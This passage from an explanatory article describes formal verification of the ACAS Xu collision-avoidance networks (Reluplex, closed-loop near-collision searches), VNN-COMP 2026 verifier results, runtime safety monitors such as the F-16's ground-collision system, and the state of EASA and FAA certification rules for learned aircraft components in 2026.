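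Two units have four on-off combinations, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that avoids checking most of them. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and looks for a forbidden output while temporarily allowing some units to break the max rule. It repairs those units one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after several repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

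### What Reluplex proved about the prototype

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the 45 networks.

| Property, simplified | Networks checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
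| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
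| Three more properties of particular regions | 1 for each | Proved |

Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 failures was acceptable, so the property was stricter than it needed to be. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and may therefore continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

The failure after a "weak left" was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to copy. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Finding the counterexample took about 11 hours, and the 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total.

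Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, which left a small gap in these proofs. It checked the accumulated error and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues did not claim that its answers were guaranteed.

### Sensible advisories that end in a near-collision

All ten properties concern a single advisory. But an encounter can last more than two minutes, with a new advisory every second, and each one changes the situation in which the network chooses the next. For example, if two aircraft were approaching head-on, 40 seconds apart, a network could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right" every second. It would satisfy the property about an intruder directly ahead because it never advises "clear of conflict". But the aircraft's heading would only wobble by 1.5 degrees, and it would fly into the intruder. If it had kept turning weakly left, it would have turned 60 degrees.

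A proof about a whole encounter therefore has to include the movement of the aircraft as well as the network, which is called closed-loop verification. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof for all 45 networks. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. A real system would have to handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe in these.

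Bak and Tran first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that each network had a finite number of possible inputs. They then worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and within 500 feet of each other horizontally. For each near-collision, their program calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that led there. It repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If it reached a point where the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision. It then replayed the encounter without rounding.

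The search usually found a genuine near-collision in less than a minute. In one, the drone flew slowly and the intruder fast, and the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but by then it was too late. A longer range might fix that. Another, more worrying near-collision would not have happened without the collision-avoidance system. An intruder was catching up from behind, and the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

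In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the end, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but a network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause.

They also proved that the version with rounded inputs never comes too close to the intruder, but only for drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour). The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, just below the proven range, they found another near-collision.

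Random simulation found far less than the backward search. In batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same height, it found an average of 17 near-collisions, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million. Even 150 million simulations of each kind missed the more extreme combinations of speeds that the backward search found. These rates don't show how often the prototype would have failed in service, because Bak and Tran chose speeds and angles evenly across the permitted range, and these are not evenly distributed in real traffic. They also didn't test the original table on the same encounters, so some of the near-collisions may come from the table or the system's limited range rather than from the networks.

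### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs each settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Of the properties tested, 139 hold and 47 are false. The best programs calculate ranges for the units, as in the small example above but with tighter bounds, and use graphics processors to examine many cases at once.

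| Network | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Question | Settled by the best program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Is the advisory right throughout a region? | 186 of 186 |
| Small controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Does the certificate hold in every state? | 12 of 12 |
| VGGNet16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 | Can altered pixels change the label? | 18 of 18 |
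| Smaller photograph classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Can slight changes alter the label? | 178 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Can slight changes alter the label? | 36 of 45, all of them "yes" |

VGGNet16 has about three times as many adjustable numbers as the version of KataGo that lost to the cyclic adversary, so size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. The range of inputs a proof covers also matters. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, a verifier can cover a large share of all possible encounters, but for a network that reads photographs, it usually covers only small changes to one picture. A proof that altering a few pixels can't make the network misread a stop sign in one photograph doesn't cover other stop signs, or the same one in snow.

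More fundamentally, nobody can specify exactly which possible camera images contain a pedestrian, so there is no exact property to prove. Researchers can partly get around this by attaching a second network that generates images. In one problem from the 2026 contest, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The second network takes the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that vary the scene, and generates the camera view, so the combined network has only four inputs. The best programs settled all 60 questions about it, but the answers apply only to scenes the second network can generate, so they don't cover a wet taxiway if it never generates one.

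Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks. The contest's image transformers have fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers, yet the winning program proved only 123 of 200 properties. Another program reported proofs of all 200, but the set was designed to contain hardly any false properties, so it would rarely expose a program that wrongly reported a proof. For large language models, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that guarantees cover protective software around the model, typical inputs or records of its behaviour, rather than the worst the model could do.

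*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends a verifier to video, three-dimensional scans and networks that process graphs. When an exact answer would take too long, the verifier can give a probabilistic one, which again does not rule out a rare failure.

Closed-loop proofs still cover only small networks. The controllers in *Closing the Loop* (2026) have between 20 and 100 units per layer, and one that keeps a car at a safe distance behind another has five layers of 20. A system like Waymo's combines several much larger networks with cameras and lidar. It also has to respond to other drivers, and nobody has an exact model of them to use in a proof.

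The verifiers can also make mistakes. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with the AI coding tool Claude Code, made no such errors. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every program to produce a proof that a separate checker can confirm. An aviation authority would then have to trust less software.

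### Protecting an aircraft from an unproved controller

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use the original table to catch a network's mistakes. They train a network to imitate the table, check its output against every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a list. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. Their networks reproduce at least 97% of the entries, so the list is short. For a simplified horizontal system, the network and the list together take up almost a thousandth of the space of the original table.

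The combination always gives the same advisory as the table, as long as the software rounds its inputs to the table's entries. It is therefore exactly as safe as the table and repeats any dangerous advisory the table contains. The method needs a complete table of right answers, which nobody has for city driving. Even for ACAS X, the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones Christensen and colleagues compressed.

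A runtime monitor needs no table of right answers, only a limit and a simple manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft on the safe side of it. Suppose a jet is diving towards the ground with a vertical speed of w. If it takes t seconds to roll upright and can then accelerate upwards at a rate of c, it loses roughly

w · t + w²/(2c)

of height before it levels out. At 200 metres per second, with one second to roll and an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, that is 200 + 500 = 700 metres. A monitor that takes over at 800 metres saves the aircraft, whatever caused the dive. As with Koopman's checker, engineers then have to verify only the monitor and its manoeuvre.

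Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind to protect human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to lose the last chance to pull up, the system rolls the jet upright and climbs. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot in Arizona who had passed out during a hard turn. It would work in the same way if a neural network were flying. The AI agents that flew the X-62A were also limited in what they could make the aircraft do.

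But a ground-avoidance system won't stop a controller from flying into another aircraft or running out of fuel. Each further hazard needs its own limit and recovery action. Two monitors can also conflict, for example if one commands a climb to avoid a hill while the other commands a descent to avoid an aircraft. The monitor also depends on accurate information. In the example above, a map that puts a ridge 150 metres too low would use up the whole 100-metre margin.

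A monitor that intervenes early gives more protection but interrupts more safe flights. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the F-16's system waits until almost the last moment. Bak and Tran's encounter with the overtaking intruder shows how much harm a badly designed intervention can do, because ACAS Xu, itself a protective system, created the danger.

### Civil rules in late 2026

Software standards for aircraft assume that engineers write down what a program must do and then trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A trained network has no line of code for "turn right if the intruder comes from the left". Regulators in Europe and the United States are still working out what should replace the link between requirements and code.

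The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest toward certifying learned components. In its concept papers, it adds checks of the training data, the training and the finished network to the usual development process, and asks for evidence that the network behaves stably throughout its operating domain. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* says the agency already applies the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design that the ordinary rules don't cover. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval for a learned component now, but has to negotiate the terms case by case.

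EASA has also proposed general rules in NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the rules would classify systems by how much authority the AI has and how much harm a failure could cause. A second proposal would connect them to the existing aviation regulations. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07, along with a third concept paper, as a proposal.

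The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published a plan but no comparable set of rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours gradual adoption, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. Weitering (2024) points out in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the plan sets no dates, whereas EASA's roadmap anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA wants applicants to disclose their use of AI early and expects to be directly involved in such projects.

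Both agencies could eventually refer to a common industry standard. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are developing one under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. They consulted on a draft in August and September 2025 and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from June 2026, still listed it as under development.

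| Document | Standing in 2026 | What it allows | Learning in service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept papers | Guidance, with a third issue proposed | Case-by-case approval through special conditions | Outside the scope of the first two |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Nothing until EASA adopts it | Not yet settled |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, not a rule | Case-by-case discussion with the FAA | Treated separately from fixed models |
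| ARP6983/ED-324 | In development in June 2026 | Would give manufacturers an agreed process | Outside the draft's scope |

None of these documents provides a ready way to approve a controller that keeps learning in flight. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. An authority can examine a fixed network once and require a new examination when the manufacturer updates it. A network that changes on every flight would soon differ from the one the authority approved, and two aircraft of the same type would no longer have the same controller.

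As far as public documents show, neither agency had approved for civil aircraft any learned function whose failure could by itself cause a catastrophe. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown how some learned systems, such as one that recognizes runway signs, could meet existing standards up to the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. The top level, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires more than these developers' methods can provide. A US government report published in June 2026 on work that ended in 2024 also describes uncertainty about how to certify learned flight control and collision avoidance (*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026)).

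Standards for reinforcement learning, the method behind KataGo, the Swift racing drone and the Centaur fighter agent, will take longer still. EUROCAE plans a study of what the new standard lacks for controllers trained this way, and the study's target date is June 2027.
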